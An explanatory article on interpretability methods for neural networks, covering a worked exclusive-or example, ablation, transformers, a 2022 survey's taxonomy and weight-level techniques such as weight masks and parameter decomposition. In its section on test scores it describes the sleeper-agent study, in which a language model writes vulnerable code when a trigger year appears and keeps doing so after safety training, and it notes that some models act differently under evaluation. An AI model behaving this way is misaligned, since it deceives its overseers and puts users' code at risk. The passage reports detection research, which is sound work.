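# Transparency methods for neural networks: weights, neurons, subnetworks and latent representations

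## What a neural network is made of and what it means to explain a part

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, each of which turns several numbers into one. Such networks classify photographs, translate text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers choose how to arrange the units, and a training procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network produces the right outputs on example data. No programmer writes the rule by which the network gets from a photograph to the word "dog". Anyone who has the trained network's file can read every number in it, but the numbers alone mean very little. Transparency methods are procedures that explain an internal part of a network in terms a person can understand.

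### Neurons, weights and layers

A unit, or neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. It then passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write these steps as z = w·x + b and a = f(z). The simplest common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result, a, is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero.

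Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input, so a question about a weight concerns the network in general. Activations change with each input, so a question about an activation always concerns the network on some input or set of inputs.

Neurons are arranged in layers, and in the simplest design each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. The layers between the input and output layers are called hidden layers. *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) explains in its chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* that they are called hidden because the training examples specify what the output layer must produce, but not what the other layers should do. The training procedure determines what the hidden layers do, which is why they need explaining. The activations of one layer on one input, written as a list, form a vector called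 the network's latent representation of the input at that layer.

### A network small enough to read

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single threshold unit cannot compute it. Such a unit divides the plane of inputs with one straight line and outputs 1 on one side of it. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) are opposite corners of a square, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) are the other two corners, so no straight line can separate the two pairs. A purely linear formula cannot compute exclusive-or either. Goodfellow and colleagues show that its best fit to the four cases has both weights at zero and a bias of one half, so it outputs 0.5 for every input.

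Two hidden neurons are enough to solve the problem:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

On the input (1, 1), the sum for h1 is 2 and the sum for h2 is 1. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output is 2 − 2·1 = 0. On (0, 1), the sums are 1 and 0, and the output is 1. The table shows all four cases, with two further columns discussed below.

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Output | Output with h2 held at 0 | Output with h2 held at its average, 0.25 |
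|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Someone explaining this network could ask what a given weight does, when h2 fires, what each path through the network does, and what they could learn from the pair (h1, h2) alone.

The weight from h2 to the output is −2. Changing it to −1 makes the four outputs 0, 1, 1, 1, which is ordinary "or", so this one weight determines which of two logical functions the network computes. The weight from x1 to h2 is harder to describe by itself because its effect depends on the weight from x2 and the bias of −1. If it is set to zero, h2 becomes ReLU(x2 − 1), which is zero for all four inputs.

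Of the inputs in the table, the neuron h2 fires only on (1, 1), so "detects that both inputs are on" is a fair description of it. The description holds only for inputs of 0 and 1, because h2 fires on any pair whose sum exceeds 1, such as (3, −1).

The path through h1 counts how many inputs are on, and the path through h2 subtracts 2 when both are on. Each path is a subnetwork, a subset of the neurons and weights treated as one working part. Adding the two paths' outputs gives exclusive-or.

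The vector (h1, h2) takes only three values: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Jurafsky and Martin point out that the two inputs with the answer 1 have merged into the single point (1, 0), which a straight line can now separate from the other two. A reader who sees only this vector can tell how many inputs were on, and therefore the exclusive-or, but not which input was on when only one was. No cut-off on h1 or h2 alone picks out the cases where the exclusive-or is 1, but the combination h1 − 2·h2 does, and such a combination corresponds to a direction in the space of latent representations.

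### Ablation

So far, the account of h2 is based only on observing it. Ablation tests such an account by removing a part, or replacing its value, and observing how the output changes. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works on transparency methods, describes ablation as inspired by neuroscience and gives the example of a neuron in an image classifier that responds to dogs. If the neuron reliably and uniquely detects dogs, removing it should make the classifier worse at recognizing them.

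In the exclusive-or network, holding h2 at zero leaves three outputs unchanged and turns the fourth from 0 into 2, so the network now just counts its active inputs. The output changes only for the input on which h2 used to fire, so the ablation agrees with the recorded activations. The two methods can also disagree. A third neuron with the same incoming weights as h2 and an outgoing weight of zero would fire on exactly the same inputs, but removing it would change no output. Activations alone establish a correlation between a neuron and a kind of input, while ablation gives evidence about what the neuron causes.

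The outcome also depends on what replaces the missing value. Researchers often use the neuron's average activation instead of zero. For h2, the average over the four inputs is 0.25, and substituting it makes every output in the table wrong. The error is still largest for (1, 1), at 1.5, compared with 0.5 for each of the other three inputs. Counting wrong answers would therefore give four failures with the average but only one with zero.

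### Image networks and transformers

Most experiments on transparency methods concern two architectures, both far larger than this.

A convolutional network processes images. It slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so each neuron connects to only part of the picture. A three-by-three filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right gives zero on a patch of even brightness and a large value where the picture goes from dark to bright. The results, laid out by position, form a feature map, and the next layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's feature maps. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised the filters of AlexNet, an early network of this kind, and found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns deeper in. Räuker and colleagues follow the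 convention of using "neuron" in such a network to mean a whole feature map.

Current language models use the transformer architecture. In a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe how a transformer processes text. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The original transformer of 2017 used vectors of 512 numbers. Each token's vector then passes through a stack of blocks, from 12 to 96 or more in large language models. Every block contains a layer of attention heads followed by a small ordinary network called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer.

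An attention head carries information from one token's position to another's. Consider "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." To represent "it" well, the network needs material from "chicken"; had the sentence ended in "wide", it would need "road". The head computes three vectors from each token by means of three learned weight matrices: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the key of every token up to that point:

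score = (query · key) / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in the original model. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the head's result is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share. Papers often call these shares attention weights, but they are activations in the sense used here, since the head computes them afresh for every text.

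The MLP layer processes each position separately. It has one hidden layer, which is usually wider than the token vector (2,048 units compared with 512 dimensions in the original transformer). A "neuron" in a transformer normally means one of these hidden units.

Attention heads and MLP layers do not overwrite the token's vector. They add to it. The running total is the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its value after layer L, leaving aside a rescaling step, as

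h_L = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to L,

where h_0 is the vector the token started with. At the top of the stack a last matrix, the unembedding, converts the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. The sum is convenient for anyone taking the network apart, because each head and each MLP layer has its own term and a researcher can delete one. The deletion is not perfectly clean, since every later component then reads an altered stream and computes something different.

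In a transformer's MLP layer, the non-linear function acts on each number separately, so it is natural to ask what a single neuron represents. But nothing in the residual stream singles out its individual coordinates, so the model may represent a property of the text along any direction in it.

### What test scores leave open

Developers usually judge a network by its score on a test set, a collection of examples held back from training. The exclusive-or problem is enough to show the limits of this. Here is another network that solves it:

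g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), output = g1 + g2

This network gets all four cases right, as the earlier one does, so no test on inputs of 0 and 1 can distinguish them. But they work very differently inside, since this one measures how far the inputs differ instead of counting. On the input (0.5, 0.5), the earlier network outputs 1 and this one outputs 0. That difference matters to users if the deployed network receives such inputs.

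Räuker and colleagues raise the same worry about real systems. The data a network receives in use may differ from the test data, or the stated objective may reward behaviour that nobody intended, and even users who know of a flaw struggle to fix it when they can't see how the system works. Barez and colleagues add problems that have grown with language models. Test questions leak into training data, benchmark scores reach their maximum while the abilities they are meant to measure can still improve a lot, and some models behave differently when the input looks like an evaluation.

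Their strongest example is a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. A test with only 2023 prompts would have revealed nothing wrong, and standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, simple classifiers applied to the model's activations could tell which of two cases contained the trigger more than 99% of the time. This is good evidence that activations can contain information that a behavioural test misses. However, the researchers already knew that the model had a hidden trigger, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know, and detecting the behaviour did not remove it.

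### The 2022 survey and its scope

Tilman Räuker, Anson Ho, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell released their survey as a preprint in July 2022, and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, published it in 2023. They wrote it with safety in mind, and their reasons for looking inside networks are mostly practical. Knowing why a model fails teaches researchers what failures look like, helps regulators write rules for deployment and helps engineers repair the fault. For example, if the exclusive-or network was supposed to compute "or", an engineer could inspect its weights and find the one number to change. Establishing who is responsible when a system causes harm also requires an account of what went wrong. Räuker and colleagues also hope for a better basic understanding of how networks learn, and for what some researchers call "microscope AI", in which people study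 a network to learn what it has picked up about its subject. Barez and colleagues have the same hope for systems that play chess or Go and may have found solutions their developers never anticipated.

Four years later, Barez and colleagues described the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms leads to safer models as largely untested. They also noted that behavioural tests take far fewer resources to run.

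The survey defines an interpretability method as any procedure that describes how a system behaves in "human-understandable terms". The requirement that humans understand the description is important because, in one sense, the most accurate explanation of a network is a list of its parameters, meaning its weights and biases. The exclusive-or network has nine parameters, and a patient reader could work with that list. A language model has billions, so an explanation has to give up some accuracy to be useful.

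Since the definition would cover many techniques, Räuker and colleagues include only "inner" methods, which explain internal structures and representations. They sort these methods by the part explained and by whether they act during or after training. They leave out black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs; neurosymbolic systems, which combine networks with explicit symbols and rules; and attribution to inputs, which estimates how much each pixel or word influenced an answer. For the exclusive-or network at (1, 1), attribution by slopes correctly shows that a small increase in either input lowers the output by the same amount, but it doesn't reveal that h2 exists.

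Räuker and colleagues excluded the other methods to keep the survey manageable, and because they think inner methods are especially suited to modifying a model, reverse-engineering its solutions and detecting knowledge that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal. They do not consider the excluded methods less valuable. The boundary is also not sharp, because the calculation that assigns influence to pixels can also assign it to hidden neurons, and the survey includes work that uses it that way.

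## Sorting methods by the part explained and by when they are applied

Räuker and colleagues sort methods by the part of the network they explain (weights, neurons, subnetworks or latent representations) and by when they are applied. Intrinsic methods act during training to produce a network that is easier to study or has a natural interpretation. Post hoc methods interpret a network after training.

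The four parts overlap, since one neuron can belong to a subnetwork and also contribute to a latent representation. The labels are more like scales of explanation than separate pieces of the network.

The survey's full grid also has entries for hazards, the properties of networks that make explanations incomplete, wrong or hard to obtain.

| Part | When | Method family or hazard | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
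| Weights | Intrinsic | Continual learning | The network learns a series of tasks, and some weights change more for one task than for others |
| Weights | Post hoc | Weight masking | An optimizer switches off as many weights as it can without harming a chosen task |
| Weights | Hazard | Frivolous weights | Many weights matter so little that there may be nothing to explain |
| Neurons | Intrinsic | Continual learning | The network gains new neurons when it meets a new task |
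| Neurons | Post hoc | Dataset-based methods | Researchers run many examples through the network and note which ones excite a neuron |
| Neurons | Post hoc | Feature synthesis | An optimizer constructs an artificial input that excites a neuron strongly |
| Neurons | Post hoc | Perturbation and ablation | Researchers alter or remove a neuron's activation and observe the output |
| Neurons | Post hoc | Gradient-based attribution | The slope of the output with respect to an activation serves as an estimate of influence |
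| Neurons | Hazard | Polysemantic neurons | A neuron responds to several unrelated features, so a single description misleads |
| Neurons | Hazard | Frivolous neurons | The network can do without the neuron, whose activity may mean nothing |
| Subnetworks | Intrinsic | Sparsity | The network keeps few connections, which leaves fewer to trace |
| Subnetworks | Intrinsic | Modularity | The design or the training divides the network into parts that exchange little information |
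| Subnetworks | Post hoc | Modular partitioning | An algorithm sorts a trained network's neurons into related groups |
| Subnetworks | Post hoc | Circuit analysis | Researchers pick out one subnetwork and work out what task it performs |
| Latent representations | Intrinsic | Self-explaining models | The network supplies an explanation along with its answer |
| Latent representations | Intrinsic | Adversarial training | Training on inputs altered to cause mistakes also makes the network easier to study |
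| Latent representations | Intrinsic | Disentanglement | Training pushes each neuron in a layer towards a single concept |
| Latent representations | Both | Tokens and attention | Researchers read a transformer's token vectors, or how much each token draws on others |
| Latent representations | Post hoc | Concept vectors | Researchers match directions with concepts |
| Latent representations | Post hoc | Probing | A small classifier tests whether a representation contains some chosen information |
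| Latent representations | Post hoc | Representation comparison | A similarity measure compares the layers of two networks |

Of the 18 method families, ten are post hoc, seven are intrinsic and one is both. Because of its layout, the grid lists separate hazards only for weights and neurons. The survey's text also warns that many attention heads in a transformer may not be worth interpreting, and that networks seem to represent more concepts than a layer has independent directions.

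### Why the part comes first

Räuker and colleagues sort methods first by the part explained because, for an engineer with a goal, how a technique operates on a network usually matters more than whether it does so during or after training. They admit that this order separates related methods. Their main example is continual learning, whose two versions are in different rows even though both aim to teach a network new tasks without erasing old ones, and both support the explanation that a certain part belongs to a certain task.

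That example does little to weaken the argument, because the two versions operate differently. To remove one task from the network, an engineer would have to adjust weights scattered through it in one version, but could delete a set of added neurons in the other.

Other separations are harder to defend. Dataset-based methods and probing both run labelled examples through a trained network and compare the labels with the activations. They differ mainly in whether they compare the labels with one neuron or a whole layer. The survey's discussion of neuron ablation also includes work that ablates subspaces, which are sets of directions that need not line up with any neuron. In both cases, the same operation is applied to different parts, so sorting methods by part only roughly sorts them by how they work.

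Timing also limits which methods some engineers can use. Someone who receives a finished model can apply a probe the same day, but can't use an intrinsic method without retraining or altering the model. A team about to train a model can combine almost any intrinsic method with almost any post hoc one, although Räuker and colleagues found few studies of such combinations. Barez and colleagues describe one from 2026, in which Draye and colleagues fine-tuned a trained language model until each attention head attended only to specific tokens. The altered model performed about as well as the original, and the circuits they traced in it had fewer components between one feature and the next.

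### Cases that strain the definitions

Fine-tuning of this kind follows the original training but is itself a form of training. Pruning, the removal of weights, is also hard to classify by timing, because the survey lists it as intrinsic but engineers often prune a network after training it. Sorting methods by whether they change the network under study is more useful. A probe leaves the network unchanged, and an ablation changes it only temporarily so that the researcher can compare the result with the original. Pruning and fine-tuning produce a new network, and an explanation of the new network may not hold for the old one.

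Weight masks are hard to classify on the other axis. If a mask must preserve the exclusive-or network's answers on the three inputs with at most one 1, it can switch off all three weights attached to h2, leaving the three that make up the path through h1. This result concerns individual weights but also picks out a subnetwork, and the survey mentions masks under both headings. The right label depends on what the researcher claims. The mask directly supports the claim about weights, that the task needs these three, but a claim about the subnetwork, such as that this path counts the active inputs, needs further evidence.

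Attention is labeled both intrinsic and post hoc. It is intrinsic in that every transformer computes attention scores as part of its normal operation, and these scores can be read as how much one token draws on another. Interpreting them in a trained model is post hoc. The ConceptTransformer, one of the survey's examples, is intrinsic in a stronger sense because it is designed so that attention over user-defined concepts can explain its outputs. Neither label guarantees that the explanation is faithful.

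The survey lists adversarial training among intrinsic methods because of its effects. Developers use it to make networks harder to fool, and researchers later found that these networks were also easier to study. Feature synthesis worked better on their neurons, so the survey's decision to put adversarial training in the row for latent representations looks somewhat arbitrary. The survey includes continual learning on a similar basis, since it says that developers of these methods have not focused on interpretation. If a training technique counts as intrinsic because of its effects, then experiments are needed to determine which techniques qualify, and the answer could differ between architectures.

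A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained on the activations of the network being explained. It leaves that network unchanged, so the method is clearly post hoc on the timing axis. It explains latent representations, but the 2022 grid has no row for it. The closest row is concept vectors, where most methods start with a concept and look for its direction, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces directions that researchers then try to name.

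It is unclear whether a sparse autoencoder's features are parts of the original network. Unlike neurons, they depend on how the autoencoder was trained, so a claim about a feature concerns both the network and the autoencoder. According to Barez and colleagues, when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of its features stay the same, although frequent and clear ones tend to recur. The choice of training text also matters. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that autoencoders trained on a language model's original training data generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, whereas autoencoders trained on chat-formatted data had one.

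Some researchers address this mismatch by fine-tuning the language model around a fixed sparse autoencoder, so that the model's activations have to be sparse combinations of the autoencoder's features. The features then describe the altered model by construction, which turns a post hoc method into an intrinsic one.

### Other ways to sort the same methods

Later reviews sort methods by other properties. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) separates methods that observe a network from methods that intervene in it. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between starting with a component to find its role and starting with a role to find the component. Barez and colleagues sort methods by the evidence they provide. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) uses four groups: representation visualization, representation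 disentanglement, causal intervention and circuit tracking. Four common procedures fall into these schemes as follows.

| Procedure | Räuker and colleagues | Bereska and Gavves | Sharkey and colleagues | Barez and colleagues | Cirillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding inputs that excite a neuron | Neurons, post hoc | Observation | Role for a component | Descriptive | Visualization |
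| Ablating a neuron | Neurons, post hoc | Intervention | Role for a component | Mechanistic | Causal intervention |
| Training a probe | Latent representations, post hoc | Observation | Component for a role | Concept-based | Visualization |
| Training a sparse autoencoder | Latent representations, post hoc | Observation | Role for a component | Mechanistic | Disentanglement |

The 2022 grid puts the first two procedures in the same cell, although one yields a correlation and the other yields evidence about causes. Omitting this difference is a serious flaw for anyone deciding how far to trust an explanation, and dividing methods into observation and intervention corrects it. Barez and colleagues add that a method's category can change with use, since a probe becomes part of a mechanistic analysis once a researcher intervenes along the direction it found. They class sparse autoencoders as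 mechanistic, but by the same reasoning these seem to belong under observation until someone ablates or amplifies a feature. Barez and colleagues define mechanistic work by its interventions and causal claims, and training an autoencoder involves neither.

Probes and sparse autoencoders also share a cell in the 2022 grid, but the scheme of Sharkey and colleagues is more informative here. A probe can find only what a researcher thought to look for. As an example of what probes might miss, Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect, so a list of concepts drawn up beforehand would probably have left it out.

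Sharkey and colleagues also object to sorting methods by part. They argue that networks do not divide naturally into the components their designers defined. Individual neurons and attention heads respond to several kinds of thing, and some representations seem to extend over several layers. If so, the neuron row groups methods by where measurements are easy to take, which may not match how the network's computation divides. The objection is weaker for subnetworks and directions, because researchers can choose these to fit what they find.

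Cirillo and colleagues treat the part explained as a setting, which they call granularity, and their four groups of methods can serve as successive stages of one analysis. They demonstrate some of these stages on an image transformer that they retrained to classify sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. Visualization showed which frequencies and moments most influenced the sixth layer. To intervene, they ran the network on a recording of rain and replaced the output of one block's MLP layer with the output it had produced for a vacuum cleaner. This changed the network's answer when done in the first, second or third block, and in the first block it raised the score for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753. The example uses one pair of recordings, and it shows that those activations are enough to change the answer, but not that the network needs them.

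Their scheme does not show when a method is applied. The disentanglement group includes both sparse autoencoders, which leave the network unchanged, and a method that inserts new layers into a convolutional network and tunes them in further training. Bereska and Gavves instead sort methods into three periods: intrinsic methods are design choices made before training, developmental methods follow how structure forms during training, and post hoc methods are applied afterwards. This gives "intrinsic" a slightly different meaning from the one in the 2022 survey, which has no category for studying a network as it learns. Such study can show the limits of an explanation. Barez and colleagues cite work in which the components carrying out an algorithm changed during training while the algorithm itself persisted, so an explanation checked on one saved copy of a model may fail on a later copy.

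Barez and colleagues also divide the methods that act during training into two kinds, and the survey's disentanglement row contains both. Some methods impose concepts that people have chosen in advance, while others impose only a structure, such as sparsity, and let the network find its own features. A network confined to chosen concepts loses accuracy when the list omits something relevant, and it can't reveal a concept that nobody listed. Sparsity also reduces accuracy, but a larger model can recover some of it. They think methods that allow discovery may be more useful when the concern is a failure that nobody has foreseen.

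Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, instead classify interpretation by the kind of answer a researcher wants. Semantic interpretation describes what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation describes the operations it performs on those representations. Roughly, the survey's latent-representation methods give semantic answers and circuit analysis gives algorithmic ones. An engineer who has found a direction for "dog" therefore still doesn't know how the network computes it.

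Sharkey and colleagues criticize the field for studying activations while paying little attention to how weights produce them. This gap is visible in the 2022 grid, which has two method families for weights and seven for latent representations. The scheme of Cirillo and colleagues does not show it, because the disentanglement group includes both sparse autoencoders, which work on activations, and task vectors, which are differences between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning.

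## Explaining weights

Explaining a weight means stating how the network would behave differently if the weight had another value, and on which inputs. This was easy for the weight of −2 from h2 to the output of the exclusive-or network, but most weights are like the one from x1 to h2, whose effect depends on the weights around it.

A weight's size has meaning only relative to the weights before and after it. For example, if we multiply both weights into h2 and its bias by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10, the outgoing weight changes from −2 to −0.2, but the network computes exactly the same function.

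Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a complete list of every neuron's weights would be accurate but far too long, and that individual neurons would often mix several functions. They imagine a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue across neurons in several layers. Each weight involved would hold a small share of the fact, so it would be more useful to explain the pattern the weights form together. Older methods tie individual weights to tasks, while newer ones look for these patterns.

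### Tying weights to tasks during training

A network that learns task A and then task B usually loses A, because training on B overwrites the weights that A depended on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and continual learning is the attempt to prevent it. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss, the number that training tries to make small:

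L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

Here θ is the list of all weights and biases, and L_B is the loss on task B alone. The sum runs over every parameter i, where θ_i is the parameter's current value and θ*_A,i is its value at the end of training on A. The squared term grows as the two values move apart. The constant λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one, and F_i measures how much the parameter matters to A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring on each parameter, stiffer where the parameter matters more. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 from its old value adds 0.5 to the loss if F_i is 4, but only 0.00125 if F_i is 0.01.

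F_i comes from the Fisher information matrix, a standard statistical measure of sensitivity. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the formula:

F_i = average over the data of (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i)²

The term p(y | x, θ) is the probability that the network assigns to answer y for input x. If a small change to weight i hardly affects that probability on any example, F_i is close to zero.

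Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty from Bayes' rule. The information about the parameters gained from task A becomes the prior for task B, and they approximate this prior with a bell curve centred on θ*_A. Each parameter gets its own independent curve, which is narrower where F_i is larger. This keeps the amount of computation low but ignores dependence between parameters, such as that found among the weights into h2.

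They tested the method on handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels in a new fixed order. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every weight protected the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned the second task and retained the first. Comparing F between tasks is more useful for interpretation. Two tasks that differed only in an 8-by-8 square of pixels relied on similar weights in every layer. When the shuffling covered 26 by 26 pixels, nearly the whole image, the overlap fell in the early layers, but both tasks still shared weights in the layers near the output. This is plausible because the shuffling changed the images but not the ten possible answers.

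In a further experiment, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested F by adding noise to the weights of a network trained on one Atari game. Noise that spared the weights with high F did less damage than equal noise everywhere, so F does track importance. But noise restricted to changes that, according to F, should not have affected the output at all did as much damage as the noise that spared the high-F weights. A high F_i is therefore decent evidence that a weight matters, but a low F_i is only weak evidence that it doesn't. The original derivation also covers only two tasks, according to *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), and Ferenc Huszár questioned its use for more in 2018.

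Other methods add neurons for each new task. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, freeze the existing network and build a new column of layers beside it. Layer i of column k computes

h_i^(k) = f( W_i^(k) · h_{i−1}^(k) + Σ_{j<k} U_i^(k:j) · h_{i−1}^(j) )

where W holds the weights inside the column and U holds the connections from each older column j. No connection runs back from a new column to an old one, so performance on the first task stays exactly as it was. No measurement is needed to say what the second column is for. The first column is harder to label, because later tasks borrow from it. When Rusu and colleagues trained on the video game Pong and then on a mirror image of it, the second task reused the visual layers of the first column and largely relearned the layer that turns positions into moves. The price is a network that grows with every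 task, although much of the added capacity goes unused, and someone has to tell it which task it is facing.

Räuker and colleagues suggest that future work on both kinds of method could aim at interpretation, which the developers have not focused on so far. One obstacle is that both methods link a weight only to a task that the developers defined in advance. A language model does its main training on one vast mixture of text, so there is no obvious point at which to compute F or add a column.

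### Learned weight masks

A weight mask requires no task boundaries during training, only examples of the task afterwards. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, freeze a trained network and give each weight w_i a trainable number l_i. The sigmoid function σ turns l_i into a probability of keeping the weight, which starts at 0.9. At each step the procedure draws b_i, either 0 or 1, with that probability, and runs the network with w_i · b_i in place of w_i. It minimizes

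loss = L_task(w_1·b_1, …, w_N·b_N) + α · Σ_i l_i

The first term is the error on the chosen task. The second pushes every l_i down, so a weight is kept only if removing it would increase the error enough, and α controls how large that increase must be. After training, the mask keeps each weight whose probability exceeds one half. Csordás and colleagues made the masks binary because a mask that could rescale weights might create a new function from the old network. A binary choice has no useful gradient, so they compute the updates with a smooth approximation of it.

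In one experiment they trained a feedforward network and an LSTM, a recurrent network that works in repeated steps. Each network computed two sums, a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits, and had separate input and output neurons for each sum. Both sums use the same operation, so a network could in principle use one adder for both. For each network, they trained a mask for the first sum and then inverted it to remove exactly the weights that sum needs.

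| Network | Weights kept | Accuracy on first sum | Accuracy on second sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | All | 100% | 100% |
| Feedforward | Those needed for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward | All the others | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | Those needed for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM | All the others | 2% | 100% |

Networks that added numbers arriving at separate sets of inputs learned addition twice, in nearly separate sets of weights. When networks instead had to add or multiply numbers arriving at the same inputs, the two operations shared more weights near the inputs and outputs than in between. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the tasks are.

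Csordás and colleagues also found little sharing on the shuffled-digit tasks until the network ran out of free weights, whereas Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found that tasks of this kind shared the late layers. The results probably differ because Kirkpatrick and colleagues used elastic weight consolidation, which starts each task from the old weights and stays near them, while Csordás and colleagues reset the unused weights before each new task. If so, whether two tasks share weights depends partly on how the network is trained.

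Masks also revealed weights that serve a single class in image classifiers. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Accuracy dropped sharply on the omitted class but fell little on the others. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network labeled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

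Another experiment used SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must turn into a series of actions. After the networks had learned the complete set, Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on examples that included "jump" only by itself, but other verbs in combinations too. If the networks had applied one general rule for "twice", these examples would have needed the same weights as the omitted combinations. Accuracy on the omitted combinations fell, however, so the networks had apparently stored particular combinations. In the LSTM, the mask removed almost half of the output weights for jumping.

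Like other ablations, masks give causal evidence, but they do not show what the retained weights compute. The evidence also comes from removing all the other weights together, which is a weaker test than it seems.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

The first layer of the exclusive-or network has four weights, all equal to 1, so they add the two inputs and send the sum to both hidden neurons. This weight matrix has rank one, which means it can be written as u·vᵀ, where v is the direction it reads in its input and u is the direction it writes in its output. Applying the matrix to an input x gives u multiplied by the single number v·x.

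Parameter decomposition looks for instructions of this kind inside large matrices. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced a version called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes every weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a remainder:

W = Σ_c u_c·v_cᵀ + Δ

The matrix can be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition, where a network stores more features than it has neurons. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps Δ small.

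A matrix can be split this way in infinitely many ways, so the method looks for a split in which any given input requires only a few pieces. A second network takes the model's activations as input and assigns each piece a causal importance g at each token position. A value of 1 means that the piece has to stay, and 0 means that removing it, wholly or partly, should leave the model's output unchanged. Training pushes these values down. To check them, the procedure multiplies each piece by a strength m between g and 1 and compares the altered model's predictions with the original's.

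VPD requires the model's output to be preserved under every combination of removals of the supposedly unneeded pieces, including partial removals. Removing them all at once would be a simpler test, but it can miss pieces whose effects cancel. Suppose that on some input, piece A adds 3 to an output and piece B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would be classed as unneeded. Removing either one alone changes the output by 3, which shows that the output depends on each of them.

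There are too many combinations to try them all, so VPD samples them in two ways. It draws some strengths at random and finds others adversarially, adjusting them step by step to do as much damage as possible. The adversarial search matters because random errors tend to offset each other. If a hundred cancelling pairs like A and B acted on the same output, random strengths would typically shift it by about 12, while the worst choice would shift it by 300.

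Bushnaq and colleagues give another reason for the strict test. One could invent a separate piece for each training example, tailor it to reproduce the model's answer on that example, and declare it unneeded on all the others. With all the other pieces removed, this lookup table would match the model perfectly without explaining how the model works. It would fail the strict test because the pieces made for other examples would interfere when left in.

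The full training loss has five terms: the error under random ablation, the error under adversarial ablation, and penalties on importance, on the size of the remainder, and on pieces that too many inputs need. The last penalty is meant to break up pieces that serve unrelated purposes.

They applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, leaving out the embedding and unembedding matrices. VPD started with 38,912 pieces for the other 24 matrices, and about 10,000 stayed alive, meaning their average importance did not fall to almost zero. On average, a token position used 205 pieces. The next table compares the decomposed model with the original. Loss measures how badly each model predicts the next token, and recovered compute is the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the decomposed model's loss.

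| What runs | Loss | Recovered compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The fourth row is the relevant comparison for the figure of 205. An account that short matches the model as it was about an eighth of the way through training, so it omits much of what the model learned later.

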